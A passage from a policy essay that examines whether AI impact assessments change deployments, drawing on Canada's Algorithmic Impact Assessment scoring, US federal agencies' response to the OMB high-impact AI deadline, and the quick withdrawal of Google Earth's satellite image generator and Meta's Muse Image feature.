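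The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a scored questionnaire. Its 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points, and its 41 safeguard questions are worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the safeguard points can take 15% off its risk score. The resulting score, as a percentage of 169, puts the system in one of four levels.

Suppose a system scores 130 risk points, or 77%, which puts it in Level IV, the highest. If the department also earns 62 safeguard points, the risk score falls to 110.5, or 65%, and the system drops to Level III. The level determines which safeguards the department must have, including the type of peer review and how much humans must be involved in decisions. No score rules a system out, since even 100% only puts it in Level IV.

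Under the instructions, departments should also choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. For questions about risk, this means a department can get a lower rating by knowing less about its own system.

Nobody appears to have published a count of systems that Canadian departments halted because of an assessment. *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) reports that departments had published 22 assessments by August 2024. The government's first AI register, released in November 2025, lists 409 systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyzed all of them and found that 44% were in development and 39% in production. The gap doesn't prove that departments broke the assessment rule, because 86% of the systems are for internal use and many don't make decisions about people. The figures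 also don't show whether an assessment ever changed a department's decision.

The United States has a stricter rule, at least on paper. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memo from the White House budget office (OMB), sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that could significantly affect people. They include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring and a way to appeal. Agencies must stop or pause any high-impact use that doesn't comply unless they publicly report and justify a waiver, as the law firm Hunton explains, whereas Article 27 has no equivalent requirement.

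The deadline was 3 April 2026. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* is based on questions to 28 agencies and on their published inventories. There is no government-wide total, but the news site's account includes these changes:

- Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to an earlier stage, and reported on compliance for 90 others.
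- The State Department retired one use that had been in a pilot, although a spokesperson said it had decommissioned none.
- The Energy Department reclassified two uses as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency reclassified one.
- The Labor Department and NASA said they had stopped or removed any uses that didn't comply, without saying how many there were.

That makes five identifiable uses that agencies retired or moved back, and three that they relabelled, which exempted them from the requirements. Some of the relabelling was probably right. One of the Energy Department's two uses was Microsoft's Copilot office assistant, which most people wouldn't consider dangerous. The five that were retired or moved back are hard to interpret, because an agency might retire a pilot that was failing anyway, and the impact assessment was only one of several requirements. As with Bard,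 a missing document may have influenced the decisions more than anything an assessor found.

Several agencies, including the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security, hadn't published an update. Homeland Security agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and check their identity against a database. A rule that requires agencies to switch off non-compliant AI has little effect if an agency can miss the deadline and keep using the system.

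### Google Earth's image generator

No HRIA in the table had an effect as quickly as a day of bad publicity did at Google in July 2026. On 30 July, Google added a tool to Google Earth that let users alter satellite images by typing what they wanted to see. Journalists and researchers use Google Earth to check whether pictures of wars and disasters are real. Henk van Ess, an open-source researcher, asked the tool for images of refugees at the Mexican border, a nuclear plant in Iran, a crash in Amsterdam and a bombed hospital in Gaza. "Nothing was refused," he told NPR (*Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky*, 2026). NPR's reporters easily made a picture of the US Capitol under water.

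Google first defended the tool by pointing to the invisible watermark on every image, The National (2026) reported. Hours later, it removed the tool while working on "stronger guardrails". According to Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026), Google also stressed that the generated pictures had never been visible to others in the main version of Google Earth. The outcome counts as "blocked or withdrawn" as long as the tool stays offline.

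No HRIA of the tool is publicly known. *Google Earth AI Fiasco Underscores Why Tech Firms Must Listen* (anlen and Gregory, 2026, in *Tech Policy Press*) argues that talking to journalists and civil society groups would have revealed the likely misuse before launch. Both writers work for WITNESS, a human rights group that had warned in 2024 about fake evidence of military operations in real places. Outsiders would almost certainly have spotted the problem, since van Ess needed only four requests. It is less certain that Google would have listened, because it had already considered misinformation, added watermarks and content filters in response, and launched anyway.

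Meta had a similar experience the same month. On 7 July it launched Muse Image, which let people make AI pictures from the photographs of adults with public Instagram accounts who had not opted out. It withdrew the feature within a week, the Chinese technology site IT Home reported.

Outcry worked quickly on these features partly because anyone could try them and post the results. Google Earth's most worried users were journalists and investigators with large audiences, and Google was giving up a day-old feature rather than a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Few of these conditions hold for a welfare model or a military cloud contract, where the people affected may never learn which software was involved. A job applicant whom Shortlist ranks last has no screenshot to share. Assessments are most needed in these cases because the public can't do the assessors' work.

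Outcry also comes too late to prevent all of the harm. People had already made fake images by the time Google removed the tool, and removing it didn't delete their copies.

### The case for assessments that change nothing visible

Defenders of impact assessments argue that a visible change to one product is too narrow a test. An assessment may also teach staff to notice problems, leave a record that others can use, or influence a later product.

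The evidence on training is encouraging but limited. Young and Kneese found that hearing from residents changed how San José's employees saw the project and made them more sensitive to public concerns. They suggest treating a slower timetable as a benefit because it gives staff time to reflect and negotiate. Participants in the Dutch FRAIA projects also reported learning from colleagues. But these are participants' impressions, collected during or soon after the work. A better study would follow the same employees to their next project and compare their decisions with those of colleagues who had never done an assessment.

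There is better evidence that assessments create useful records. Nearly half of the 22 assessments that Kaye counted in Canada came from the immigration department. For clients of the immigration lawyer Will Tao, these are the main public source of information about the software that helps decide their cases. The department published one of them with an analysis of how a tool for sorting work permit applications affected different groups. Lawyers, who had requested such analyses before with little success, learned from it that an applicant's travel history and country of origin could affect how the department categorised the application. Tao praised this disclosure, and his praise is more convincing because he has criticised the assessment process.

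The department hadn't necessarily changed the tool, but a lawyer who knows what the tool considers has a better chance of challenging a decision. This benefit depends almost entirely on publication. The FRAIA for Smart Check may contain equally useful information, but Amsterdam hasn't released the document, so an applicant's lawyer can't use it.

The claim that an assessment influenced later products is the hardest to check. Microsoft's 2018 HRIA and BSR's Myanmar report are plausible examples of delayed influence. But a company can claim such influence for almost any old assessment, because people working on later products may have remembered it. The argument would be stronger if Microsoft named one product that it refused, restricted or redesigned because of what it learned from the 2018 assessment.
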